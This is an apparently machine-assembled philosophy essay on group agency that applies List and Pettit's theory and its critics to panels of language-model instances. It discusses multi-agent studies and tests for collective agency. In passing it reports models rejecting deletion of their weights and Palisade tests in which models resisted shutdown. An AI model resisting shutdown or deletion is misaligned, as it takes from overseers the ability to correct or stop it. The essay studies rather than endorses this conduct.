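Moen argues that the case for group agents depends on members voting sincerely, which they often have reason not to do. In one of his examples, a committee of three decides whether a junior academic should get tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks the candidate is both, another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. If they vote sincerely under the premise-based procedure, she gets tenure, although two of the three are against it.

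Suppose that those two members care most about the outcome. Under the premise-based procedure, the member who admires her research votes against it, the member who admires her teaching votes against that, and she does not get tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they can vote against tenure directly, with the same result. If they care most about the committee's reasons instead, she gets tenure under either procedure, because under the conclusion-based one they would vote for tenure to protect their judgements on research and teaching. Moen finds the same pattern when the committee adopts the consistent set of judgements closest to its members' opinions. He concludes that the members' preferences determine the result, and that the group's procedure for correcting itself has no further effect.

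The park panel is even more vulnerable. If A believes q but votes against it, q fails two to one, and the panel no longer recommends closure.

Moen adds that strategic voting can make a group deny what all its members know. Three members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will support climate policies if it accepts this premise and two others. Two members oppose such policies, so they vote against all three premises, and the party officially denies that emissions cause warming. An agent is supposed to form mostly true beliefs from its evidence, but the party denies this claim even though the evidence is plain and every member has seen it. Moen thinks we can explain the denial only by looking at the members.

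A better voting rule would not solve the problem. Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that, for connected propositions, any rule that meets a few basic conditions either makes one person a dictator or gives someone an opportunity to change the result by voting insincerely. List and Pettit hope members might come to approve of sincerity in one another and disapprove of strategic voting, though they admit this is hard to bring about. Moen doubts it would work where most members like the result of strategic voting.

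One good reply is that members can vote strategically on a premise only if they know which conclusion it will support. Panel members who voted on the noise in March, before anyone had mentioned the gates, could not have slanted their votes to keep the park open. Those earlier judgements may then constrain the panel in a way no member planned, unless the members reopen them.

Individuals also deny the obvious for convenience. A smoker may persuade himself that cigarettes are harmless, and we still regard him as an agent. The smoker has deceived himself, whereas nobody in Moen's party is deceived. Still, someone who knows that the party is determined to oppose climate policies could have predicted its denial without knowing how any particular member voted.

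Moen accepts that strategic voting leaves the group's judgements consistent. But in most of his cases, the group loses its independence from its members' preferences, so it fails Pettit's test. His argument therefore shows that a suitable constitution cannot by itself make a group an agent in its own right. How many groups pass the test depends on how often their members vote sincerely, which has to be studied in actual committees.

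### How do we know what a group intends?

Flanagan thinks that List and Pettit have drawn the wrong conclusion from their theorem. On his reconstruction, they argue that the intentions people ascribe to groups are all rational, and that no rule for deriving these intentions from members' attitudes could make them all rational. They conclude that some group intentions do not follow from members' attitudes by any rule. In his view, they silently assume that we can identify a group intention even if it follows no rule.

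Flanagan rejects the premise. A person can tell us what she intends, and we trust her because she has special access to her own mind. A group has no such access and cannot give first-person testimony. So, Flanagan argues, we can find out what a group intends only by applying a rule, such as majority, to its members' attitudes. If every group intention we can identify follows a rule, and such rules sometimes produce contradictions, then we have to give up the claim that groups are rational. Courts seem to be an example. When the majorities on a court contradict each other, the judges do not vote again on which opinion to revise, yet people still talk about what the court intended.

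The contrast with individuals seems too sharp. We can see that a dog wants to go out without its telling us, and without knowing how its brain produced the desire. Similarly, watching a company sell its shops may show us that it intends to leave a market. Groups can also authorize someone to speak for them, which is part of Pettit's recent account. Flanagan could answer that we recognize the spokesperson only because we know the rule that authorizes her. But that rule may establish only that her word counts as the group's, which leaves her free to keep what she says consistent.

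Flanagan also concedes a point that limits his conclusion. List and Pettit officially deny that the straw-vote procedure is a rule, but he points out that their own example describes one, since a majority decides which judgement to revise. He allows that an intention reached this way would presumably be rational. A group that used the procedure successfully could therefore form rational intentions by following a rule. His objection is that we ascribe intentions to many groups that don't use such a procedure. That is a reason to be more careful about which groups we call rational agents, but it does not support singularism.

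### Do the conditions describe real committees?

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, ask what the four conditions have to do with actual groups. They draw on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. The Board writes the rules that companies in more than a hundred countries follow when they report their finances.

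The Board violated all four conditions. Two men had chosen its first fourteen members, largely for being like-minded, so the full range of possible opinions was never likely to appear. The Board withdrew one draft because its definition of "liability" conflicted with the Board's own framework, but kept a very similar definition in a published standard. Members who wanted companies to value their assets at current market prices dominated discussions through force of personality, and being native English speakers helped them. In 1995 the Board's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards, or the international stock-exchange regulator would not endorse any of its standards. To save time, it copied much of an American standard almost word for word, and its members voted for it with little discussion of the details.

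Alexander and Morley also deny that most of the conditions are good ideals. Boards often need to give experts more weight than others, which violates anonymity. People form beliefs partly by considering how those beliefs fit together, so it is hard to see why a group should have to judge each proposition separately. They think only consistency is a reasonable general demand.

List and Pettit can accept much of this. Their own solution is to abandon systematicity, so they neither recommend it nor claim that groups satisfy it. The theorem shows which methods a group cannot rely on if it wants to be consistent. The Board's shared outlook may have helped it avoid some contradictions, but its two definitions of "liability" suggest that like-minded members are not enough to ensure consistency.

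The more damaging criticism is that List and Pettit, as Alexander and Morley read them, wrongly infer that when systematicity fails, we can no longer explain the group through its members. The members of the Board's predecessor voted for a standard because they feared that the organization would lose its authority, which is a good explanation in terms of individuals. The premise-based panel is another counterexample, since the votes and the procedure explain its judgement completely.

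List and Pettit call the autonomy they ascribe to group agents "epistemological rather than ontological", so they might be claiming only that in practice we cannot keep track of a group by studying its members. Alexander and Morley find this claim uninteresting, because being hard to explain is not the same as being irreducible. But it may be all that List's argument needs, since he relies on what our best theories can currently explain. Alexander and Morley still think that some groups deserve to be called agents, even though we can explain them entirely at the level of individuals. If they are right, a group can be an agent without being irreducible to its members, so a singularist has to do more than refute irreducibility.

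### What happens to the members?

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) accepts that groups can be agents but objects that List and Pettit cannot combine this with the individualism they want to keep. List and Pettit have given up the claim that facts about group agents reduce to the psychology of individuals, but they still hold, and Rovane denies, that people who take part in a group agent remain individual agents in their own right.

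Suppose the panel's members really do reason together. When A works out what the panel should say about the gates, A starts from what the panel has accepted, including p, which A personally rejects. Rovane would say that these thoughts belong to the panel's point of view, and that A's own point of view is what remains, which is somewhat smaller than a whole human being's. She calls this "rational fragmentation". She concludes that no agent is given by nature, because effort and will can create agents of various sizes, including several within one human being.

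Rovane also finds it peculiar to begin with voting and then repair its results. Members who vote the same way often have different reasons, which will lead them to vote differently on the next issue. Nobody should therefore expect their combined votes to show the pattern of a single mind. She would rather ask what rationality requires of any agent and whether a group can meet those requirements.

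One can dispute the claim about fragmentation. A club treasurer may spend the afternoon reasoning about what the club can afford and the evening reasoning about her own rent. If the club's plans start to seem wrong to her, she can compare them with her own values and resign. She makes that comparison from a point of view that includes both sets of reasons, which suggests that she remains one agent throughout. Pettit's account of membership relies on her remaining one agent, since he holds that we can be responsible for what we do as members of a group.

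Rovane could answer that the treasurer has only partly joined in the club's agency, and that fragmentation begins when members stop making such comparisons. She offers her account as a standard for judging how clearly a group counts as an agent, not as a realistic model of how very large groups make decisions. By that standard, most committees probably leave their members intact, and for the same reason it is doubtful that the committees are agents.

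If fragmentation is common, an individualist would have to give up the assumption that each human being is always exactly one agent. But this need not undermine the other individualist theses. What human beings think and do could still determine what the panel thinks, and no social law would override anyone's reasons.

### Individualism without singularism

Vertical individualism does not settle whether singularism is true. Moen is a singularist and List and Pettit are not, but all three deny that mysterious forces control people in groups. Pettit uses vertical individualism when he explains how people form group agents. He argues that they do so only by intentionally going along with what the group requires of them, and in a note he distances himself from Durkheim's idea that social facts coerce people from outside. Members may have no acceptable alternative, like workers who would otherwise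 starve, but they still know what they are doing.

Group agency in general does not require this. Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as agents, although he thinks the insects play their parts more or less mechanically. A collectivist could therefore believe in human group agents too, but would disagree with Pettit about how people come to form them.

The argument does not settle the horizontal question. Three of Hobbes's mushroom men, able to think before they met, could cast the same votes on p, q and r as three people who learned to think by correcting one another. The premise-based procedure would then give both groups the same answer. Group agency is therefore compatible with both cells in the individualist row of the table of four combinations, and an atomist has no special reason to be a singularist.

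List's argument depends on some explanatory holism, because its first premise implies that we cannot replace explanations that cite a group's beliefs and goals. An explanatory individualist has to reject that premise, but can accept the discursive dilemma, set-wise supervenience, and even group agents of the kind that Alexander and Morley allow.

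## Which combination does group agency require when the members are AI systems?

List argues for group agents in a paper about the parallel between organized groups and AI systems. His three conditions for agency are representations, goals and a capacity to act on them. He thinks firms and sufficiently autonomous robots can both meet these conditions, because an agent's "hardware" can be social or electronic as well as biological. He also suggests that we can view group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social.

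List also says that the parallel between group agents and AI systems is limited, because people constitute a group agent but engineers only cause an AI system to be as it is. A group agent's attitudes therefore plausibly supervene on its members' attitudes, while an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on its engineers'. If a group agent were made up of AI systems, those systems would constitute it, as a committee's members do, and the people who built them would only be among its causes.

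In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might progress from roughly human-level ability to exceeding what large organizations can do. In one of the four routes they describe, AI agents form group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated corporations. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and admit that such collectives are poorly understood. In their extreme case, all the members are copies of a single agent. Philosophers had not settled whether AI systems can be members of group agents when the Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop in Oxford in July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, whose organizers listed this among their questions.

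### What are the individuals?

Suppose the town replaces its advisory panel of three people with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training. The town runs three instances of the model at once. They share the same weights, but one has read the residents' complaints, another the police log and the third the groundsman's reports. Each judges the same three premises about the noise and the gates as the people did. It is not obvious how many individuals are on the new panel.

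If the individual is the model, the panel has only one member. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gave against this view. A model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. The model is also too small a base for the supervenience claim, because two panels with the same weights can make different recommendations if their instances have read different documents. The weights determine how likely an instance is to give each answer in a given context, but not which contexts arise.

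The second candidate is the instance. Pieces of hardware are poor candidates because a single conversation may pass through servers in different states, and one chip may serve many conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. If the town switches to a newer model halfway through, the panel keeps its members on Chalmers's view but acquires new ones on Beckmann and Butlin's.

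Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be an individual, because only the transcript and the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also stores and reuses results from its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B predicts a token (a word or part of one) after 100 others, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The number proves little by itself, since a large spreadsheet has as many links. Their better point is that the links carry information the model has already interpreted, such as who a name refers to.

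Instances of one model can also disagree, which the discursive dilemma requires. If all three had read the same documents and chose their answers without any randomness, they would be unanimous, and a unanimous panel never faces the dilemma. But operators usually let chance play some part in a model's choice of words. Suppose that each instance accepts each premise with probability 2/3, independently of everything else. The chance that majorities accept all three premises but reject the conclusion is then

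(20/27)³ − 4160/19683 ≈ 0.195,

where 20/27 is the chance that a majority accepts a given premise and 4160/19683 is the chance that a majority accepts all three together. So even exact copies could face the dilemma about one time in five. Real copies would probably face it less often, because their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Instances alone are not quite enough for supervenience either. The human panel's members and founders determined its procedure by what they did and accepted. An AI panel's procedure may be a short program that collects the answers, and the instances may never have seen it. The same judgements from the instances can then lead to closure under one program but not another. An individualist could add the programmer to the supervenience base. But a disk fault could change the program without anyone doing anything, which would be the same kind of counterexample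 as Epstein's ballot cards.

The panel's memory raises a similar problem. Suppose an instance judged in March that the noise was serious, saved this to a file, and then stopped running. If the file is later corrupted to read "not serious", later instances will plan on that assumption. On a human panel, somebody would probably remember the vote and correct the minutes, but this panel has no memory other than the file.

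The third candidate therefore includes the tools and records. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to adopt different definitions of what they are. Under one definition, a model is its weights "together with the tools, access and memory you act through", and losing a tool leaves it diminished but still itself. Models trained on this definition rejected the deletion of their weights in 19–70% of responses, and four of the five models tested did so less often than when the definition mentioned only the weights. The results suggest that training can change what a model treats as itself, but they don't show what the individual is.

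Including the program and the files restores supervenience but creates two problems. The three members now overlap because the same file is part of each, so correcting it changes all three at once. The base also contains a record of the panel's conclusions, so it already includes part of what the individualist wanted to explain.

Another approach is to count agents by their goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. By this standard, three instances with a shared goal might be one agent. The panel would then be an individual, so the question of whether a group can be an agent over and above its members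 would not arise. Arbel and colleagues concede that separate sets of beliefs and desires are very difficult to find when a system makes many copies of itself.

They also cite tests by Palisade Research, in which several models resisted shutdown more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. They take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models also read in the same sentence that they would never run again, which might have had an effect by itself.

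For group agency, it seems best to count the instances as the individuals and to list the program and the records separately in the supervenience base. This is an inference from the debate about human groups, not a published position. It leaves open whether the panel is an agent in addition to its members, which the other choices tend to settle by definition. The resulting claim is weaker than ontological individualism, because the panel's judgements supervene on its members together with the program and the records, which are not individuals.

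### Do collective biases override the members?

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of language-model instances that had to agree on a word. In each step, two randomly chosen instances each picked one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each instance remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions mentioned its own score but not the population. The researchers tested eleven word pairs on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, without mixing models, and ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times with 24 instances.

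With two words and five remembered meetings, an instance can be in only (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 memory states. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word in each state, then simulated populations from these probabilities instead of calling the model at every step.

An instance's "individual bias" is its preference before it interacts with other instances. Interaction sometimes strengthened this preference and sometimes produced a collective preference where the instances had been neutral. It could also reverse the preference, as when Llama instances initially preferred "straight" to "gay" but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with nearly identical starting preferences could also settle on different words. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

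Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. When GPT instances chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the population grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two instances for one combination to about 10,000 for another. Large Llama populations were an exception for two of the word pairs, because many runs never reached agreement.

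Flint and colleagues write that interaction can "override" the preferences of the model. If they meant this in Pettit's sense, they would have found a collectivist law. Whether they did depends on what produces the result, which they describe for very large populations with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of instances in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an instance in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. These chances come from the model's measured responses, and the equation has no separate term for a collective force.

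A simpler case with invented numbers shows how a reversal can happen. Two instances choose between words A and B. Each picks A with probability 0.6 at first, and B with probability 0.9 after any mismatch. Once they match, they repeat the word. They agree on B immediately with probability 0.16 and disagree at first with probability 0.48. The chance that they eventually settle on B is

0.16 + 0.48 × 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.63.

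Both instances initially favoured A, but they usually end up choosing B, even though each always acts on its own dispositions. Similarly, two people might each slightly prefer to meet at the café, but both go to the station whenever they have missed each other.

In Pettit's terms, the regularity is an ordinary social law, because the members' dispositions and the circumstances together entail it. Flint and colleagues do not discuss Pettit, so this classification is an inference from their results. The group reverses only the preference with an empty memory, which is one of 1,365 entries.

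The simulations could not have revealed an overriding law, however, because every simulated choice came from the measured dispositions. Such a law could only have shown up in the comparison between the simulations and direct runs of the models, where the researchers report close agreement. The prompt also asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would do, so the dispositions may be those of a forecaster and not a participant.

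The population has a collective bias but no collective goal, so predictable behaviour alone does not make it a group agent. Each instance tries to match its current partner, and nothing adjusts the population's behaviour to bring about agreement on a word.

Even so, collectivism is easier to imagine for AI systems than for people. It was hard to see how a suicide rate could cause anyone's hand to go up. But an operator can prevent an instance from writing any word except "yes", and if every town's panel ran under this restriction, every panel would vote "yes", a regularity that would hold whatever the instances were disposed to say. One could object that these instances are no longer voting, just as a person whose hand someone else lifts has not voted.

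Software can also outflank the members. Suppose a program discards every instance that votes no and starts another until one votes yes. If each instance has only a 10% chance of voting yes, the program will get a yes within 44 attempts 99% of the time. Every instance votes as it is disposed to, but the town almost always gets a yes, even when the evidence leads most instances to vote no. As with the villages that survived raids, whether this counts as an outflanking law depends on whether we include the selection among the circumstances. Unlike the villagers, though, the instances have almost no influence on the result.

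### Does a model follow rules alone?

Language models depend heavily on other minds, because people wrote most of the text they learned from. Genewein and colleagues mention that systems trained mainly on human abstractions may be unable to form new concepts from raw data. Even if that is true, it establishes only causal dependence, which Pettit's atomist accepts. The social holist has to show that interaction partly constitutes a model's ability to think.

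An atomist can answer that a model follows rules alone. An instance might write a program to sort shapes into regular and irregular ones, run it, find that it misclassifies an octagon, and correct its mistake. This resembles the woman who discovered that she chose badly shaped stones at dusk. The atomist can also use Davidson's lightning. If a random electrical fault happened to produce the weights of a capable model, the result would respond just as the trained model does, though nobody had ever taught it anything. (An ordinary copy is a weaker example, because a holist can say that it inherits the history of the original.)

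A holist can answer that this instance only appears to follow rules on its own. When it checks whether an octagon is regular, it relies on a standard that people established by correcting one another. Training doesn't clearly make the model a participant in that practice. A procedure adjusts the weights after each poor prediction, and the model cannot dispute the adjustment or ask whether the text was wrong. That is closer to how Pettit's pigeon learned about triangular doors than to a disagreement between friends. On this view, a model starts to think, if it ever does, when an instance argues with someone about a window and both believe they are tracking the same property.

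Other instances of the same model would be rather poor at correcting its errors. A majority of eleven people is very reliable only if their errors are independent. If eleven copies all misjudge the same 10% of windows, their majority will also be wrong 10% of the time. Giving the copies different documents or camera angles would help, but it might never reveal a blind spot that comes from their shared weights.

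On Beckmann and Butlin's view, a conversation is part of what makes an instance the individual it is. This doesn't help the holist, because it concerns the instance's identity and not its ability to think. The "conversation" may also contain only the instance's own notes and tool outputs.

The atomist's answer seems better, for much the same reasons as in the human case. The holist can keep Pettit's thesis because it is only about human beings. So one could be a social holist about people and an atomist about AI systems, though this too is an inference from Pettit's definitions.

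### Which combinations allow a group agent?

The answer depends on how much we require of an agent. List's three conditions are fairly easy to meet, and Pettit's robot that sets bottles upright probably meets them. A group that reasons also repairs conflicts among its judgements, as a panel using the straw-vote procedure does.

| | Could the AI panel meet List's three conditions? | Could it reason through its members? |
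|---|---|---|
| Individualism and atomism | Yes | Yes |
| Individualism and social holism | Yes | Yes, if the instances have had the interaction that thinking requires |
| Collectivism and atomism | Yes, if whatever overrides the instances responds to evidence | Only where nothing overrides them |
| Collectivism and social holism | Yes, on the same condition | Only where nothing overrides them, and they must also be free to correct one another |

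These verdicts apply the definitions of List and Pettit to cases that they did not discuss.

If individualism and atomism are both true, each instance could follow rules on its own, and nothing overrides its responses. Three such instances can run the premise-based procedure, so the panel's recommendation can depend on their judgements about all the premises, as the human panel's did. If social holism is true instead of atomism, the instances need a history of interaction before they can think. As with Hobbes's mushroom men, the horizontal question affects what the members must have gone through first, but not whether the panel can be an agent.

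Whether collectivism combined with atomism allows group agency depends on the program. If a program makes the panel recommend closure after every riot whatever the evidence, the panel isn't acting on any beliefs about the park. Another program might compare the latest evidence with the panel's recorded goals and replace any vote that would frustrate them. The whole system could then represent the facts, have goals and act on both, like a beehive, which Pettit counts as an agent. But it could not reason through its members wherever the program replaced their votes.

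If collectivism and social holism are both true, the instances can think only if they can correct one another. A program may therefore replace their final votes, but not everything they write to each other. Even this restriction does not apply to a system that only has to meet List's conditions, because its members need not be thinkers.

Minimal group agency is compatible with all four combinations, but a group that reasons through its members requires individualism, at least where those members do the reasoning. Both kinds of group agency require singularism to be false, provided we count the instances rather than the whole system as the individuals.

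Some philosophers would reject the minimal standard as too weak. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes an enactivist account, on which an agent must draw its own boundaries, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its interactions with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded on these grounds that current language models are not agents. A panel of such models would probably fail too, since the town sets the panel's boundaries. But many committees of people might also fail this standard, so the objection is not specific to AI members.

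Fourie also reports the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, who have conscious minds, while the corporation itself has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If the instances aren't conscious, Velasquez cannot trace the panel's intentions back to real intentions in its members, so he would presumably say that neither the panel nor its members have any. List would disagree, because his conditions do not mention consciousness. Which collectives meet those conditions is partly an empirical question, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) and *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) propose ways to investigate it.

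A collective can also satisfy List's conditions and still fail Pettit's test of independence from its members. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate limited powers to other systems. They predict that A-corps whose managers delegate to systems with conflicting goals will waste resources and fail, so the survivors will pursue coherent goals. But they expect those goals to match the managers' own. If a single instance is the manager and decides everything, the company has only the manager's opinions.

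## How can one test whether an AI collective acts as one agent?

One can test whether a company run by AI systems acts as one agent by checking whether it behaves as a single agent with goals would. Nobody can observe the company's goals directly, and studying its members one at a time may not reveal them. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond propose such a test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They do not claim that this is all there is to agency, and their test ignores what the members think about one another, which many philosophers of collective action consider essential.

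### Two models of one group

The test compares two models of the same group. For the AI panel that advises on the park, a detailed model describes what each of the three instances reads, how it answers, and how the program combines the answers. In a coarse model, the panel is a single agent that wants quiet streets and recommends whatever would produce them.

Two maps connect the models. The value map turns a detailed outcome into a coarse one, for instance the instances' answers into the panel's recommendation. The intervention map turns a change to the members into a change to the single agent. If the town tells every instance to care more about dog walkers, the corresponding change might be that the panel gives dog walkers more weight. Write y for a change to the members, τ for the value map and ω for the intervention map. The coarse model passes if, for every change y that ω covers,

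τ(what the members do after y) = what the single agent does after ω(y).

We can make the change, watch the members and translate the result, or we can translate the change and work out what a single rational agent would do. Both methods must give the same recommendation or, if chance is involved, the same probabilities.

Past behaviour alone would not show whether the panel acts as one agent. Suppose it has recommended closure after every complaint. It may want quiet, or its program may produce that recommendation whatever the instances answer. We can tell which by making locked gates increase the noise and letting the instances find out. A panel that wanted quiet would then stop recommending closure.

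The test also needs a rule that excludes trivial agents. A stone counts as perfectly rational if we give it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in its circumstances would change how it chooses.

The value map is a supervenience function because it assigns one coarse outcome to each detailed outcome. It also allows multiple realization, since many detailed outcomes can map to the same coarse one. But such maps also exist for groups that nobody would call agents. For example, the positions of all the pedestrians in a street determine how many are on the north pavement, so that number supervenes on their positions. The requirement about interventions distinguishes agents from such groups, because the single agent's goals have to predict how the group responds to a change.

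The value map, unlike set-wise supervenience, allows each detailed variable to help determine at most one coarse variable. Under the premise-based procedure, the instances' answers about the noise, its source and the gates already determine the panel's judgements on those premises, so the map cannot use those answers again for the recommendation. A modeller can get around this by treating the program's announcement as a separate event that the answers cause. The coarse model then represents the dependence of one judgement on many, which List and Pettit emphasize, as the panel drawing a conclusion from its premises.

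The intervention map is the weaker part of the test. It can cover only some changes, and Jørgensen and colleagues think that any further limits should come from the application rather than the definition. An investigator who considered only convenient changes could make a great many groups pass. A stronger version requires every setting of the coarse model to correspond to some change in the detailed one. This excludes coarse agents with goals that no change to the members could produce, but the investigator still has to decide which changes to the members matter.

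### An actor and a critic

The test can find a goal that no member has. In actor-critic systems, a common design for programs that learn from rewards, the critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims only to choose actions with high predicted reward. Neither aims at the reward itself, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that, in a version with a single decision, the pair passes the test as one agent that aims at the reward.

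Suppose a robot gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the left room and 0.1 in the right room. Its first action leads to the left room with probability 0.3, and its second with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the first action, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the second,

so the actor takes the second. If we now swap the rewards between the rooms, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices.

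This result solves a small puzzle. An existing method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggested that neither the actor nor the critic had any incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in, although the system as a whole plainly behaves as if it has one. In 2023 Zachary Kenton and colleagues had proposed redrawing the system as a single agent, but gave no argument for doing so.

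The proof assumes that the critic predicts as well as possible. If someone fixed its predictions at false values, the actor would follow them away from the reward. The coarse model contains no critic, so the intervention map does not cover this change and the pair still passes the test. Leaving this change out is reasonable only if nothing is likely to interfere with the critic.

Members who share a goal may still fail the test. Suppose two instances must each recommend a fence or a night warden. Each gets two points if they agree on the warden, one point if they agree on the fence, and nothing if they disagree. If each chooses the best response to the other's choice, both can end up recommending the fence, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the warden. Arbel and colleagues, who count agents by their goals, would probably treat these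 two instances as one agent, but on this test they are two. They would pass if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice, so the result depends on how the members reason as well as on their goals.

### When no collective agent can arise

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that can rule out a collective agent. It applies when no member ever changes its rule for choosing, whatever else changes, and the coarse model distinguishes all the situations to which the members respond differently. If the coarse model then passes the stronger version of the test, the group is not a non-trivial agent in that model.

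The reason for the first condition is that when every member keeps its old rule, the group responds to each situation as it did before, whereas a non-trivial agent would sometimes change its response. Suppose three noise meters each vote for closure whenever the noise exceeds 60 decibels. If locked gates began to attract louder crowds, the meters would still vote for closure.

The second condition is necessary because a model that merges different situations can make a group look adaptive. Suppose the members of a panel vote for closure after noise on Fridays but never after noise on Mondays, and the coarse model records only "noise". If the noise moves from Mondays to Fridays, the panel will seem to have changed its response to noise, although no member has changed its rule.

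It is less clear how the proposition applies to language models, because whether an instance has a fixed rule depends on what the modeller counts as part of the rule. An instance that reads that locked gates make the noise worse may stop voting for closure. The modeller can treat what it has read as part of the rule, which has then changed, or as part of the situation to which the same rule is applied. On the second description, an instance with fixed weights always follows a fixed rule for turning text into answers, and the proposition might rule out any agent made of such instances. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and would like a more complete theory. One use would be to check whether AI systems meant to argue against each other before a judge have begun to pursue a common goal.

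### Countries as agents

To try out the test, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses how much to pollute, and each citizen has a utility of the form

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and the numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus benefit from some pollution at home and dislike pollution overall. The researchers lowered the citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the five countries would end up if each responded to the others.

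The coarse model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form. A neural network learned the intervention map from 1,000 sets of changes, and the researchers tested it on 500 new ones. Their baseline predicted the pollution levels the countries had chosen before any change. The table gives the average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

| How the country decides | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
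|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: citizens report their utilities, payments reward honesty, and the country maximizes the total | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting: the country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: a lottery picks one citizen, whose utility decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a country is exactly an agent of the required kind, because the sum of its citizens' utilities, (Σa)·q − (Σb)·q² − (Σd)·Q², has the same form as each citizen's own utility. The error of 0.062 therefore comes from the network's imperfect learning. Nobody has a similar proof for median voting, but its error is only a little more than twice as large.

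With a random dictator, treating the countries as agents predicted their behavior worse than the baseline did. This may reflect the lottery more than a lack of agency. Once the lottery has picked a citizen, the country pursues that citizen's goals quite consistently, but neither method can predict who will win. If the same citizen decided every time, the country would fit the coarse model exactly.

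The simulation is only a proof of concept, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge. It also makes the test easier to pass, because the coarse model assumes the same form of utility that they gave the citizens.

### Why median voting fails Pettit's test

Suppose five citizens want pollution levels of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, given what other countries are doing. Under median voting, their country chooses 5. The country's attitude follows mechanically from its citizens' attitudes on the same issue, so the country fails Pettit's test. But treating such countries as agents removed almost 90% of the baseline error.

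The behavioural test measures how well a single set of goals predicts a group's response to change, while Pettit's test concerns how the group's attitudes arise and whether they can depart from its members' attitudes on the same question. A company whose AI manager decides everything could easily pass the behavioural test and fail Pettit's. Conversely, suppose a panel closes a park if and only if most members want the benches painted green. Its decision to close the park does not follow from the members' views on closing it, so Pettit's objection does not apply, but no sensible goal would predict what the panel does.

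The behavioural test is more useful for predicting how a network of AI systems will react to new instructions. However, it does not fully address Jørgensen and colleagues' motivating worry that simple systems might together form an agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has. A country that votes by median passes the behavioural test even though its goals are roughly those of its middle citizens. An investigator therefore also has to compare the group's goals with those of its members. On that comparison, the reward-seeking actor and critic would look quite different from the median-voting country. Pettit's test covers part of this comparison.

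Passing the behavioural test also doesn't show that we have to ascribe agency to a group to explain what it does, as List's argument for group agents requires. In the simulation, the detailed model of the citizens generated the results that the coarse model was meant to predict. Treating countries as agents saves computation and lets us ask how one country would react to another's policy, but someone with the detailed model wouldn't need to treat them that way.

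### Ten players and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl looks for structure among the members instead of goals in the group's behaviour. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, he had groups of ten GPT-4.1 instances play a guessing game. In each round, every instance names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The instances cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

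The game is hard for players who all respond alike. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten players guess 14, the sum is 140, which is too high, and if they all guess 13, it is 130, which is too low. The group can win if seven players guess 14 and three guess 13, but that requires some players to respond differently from others to the same message.

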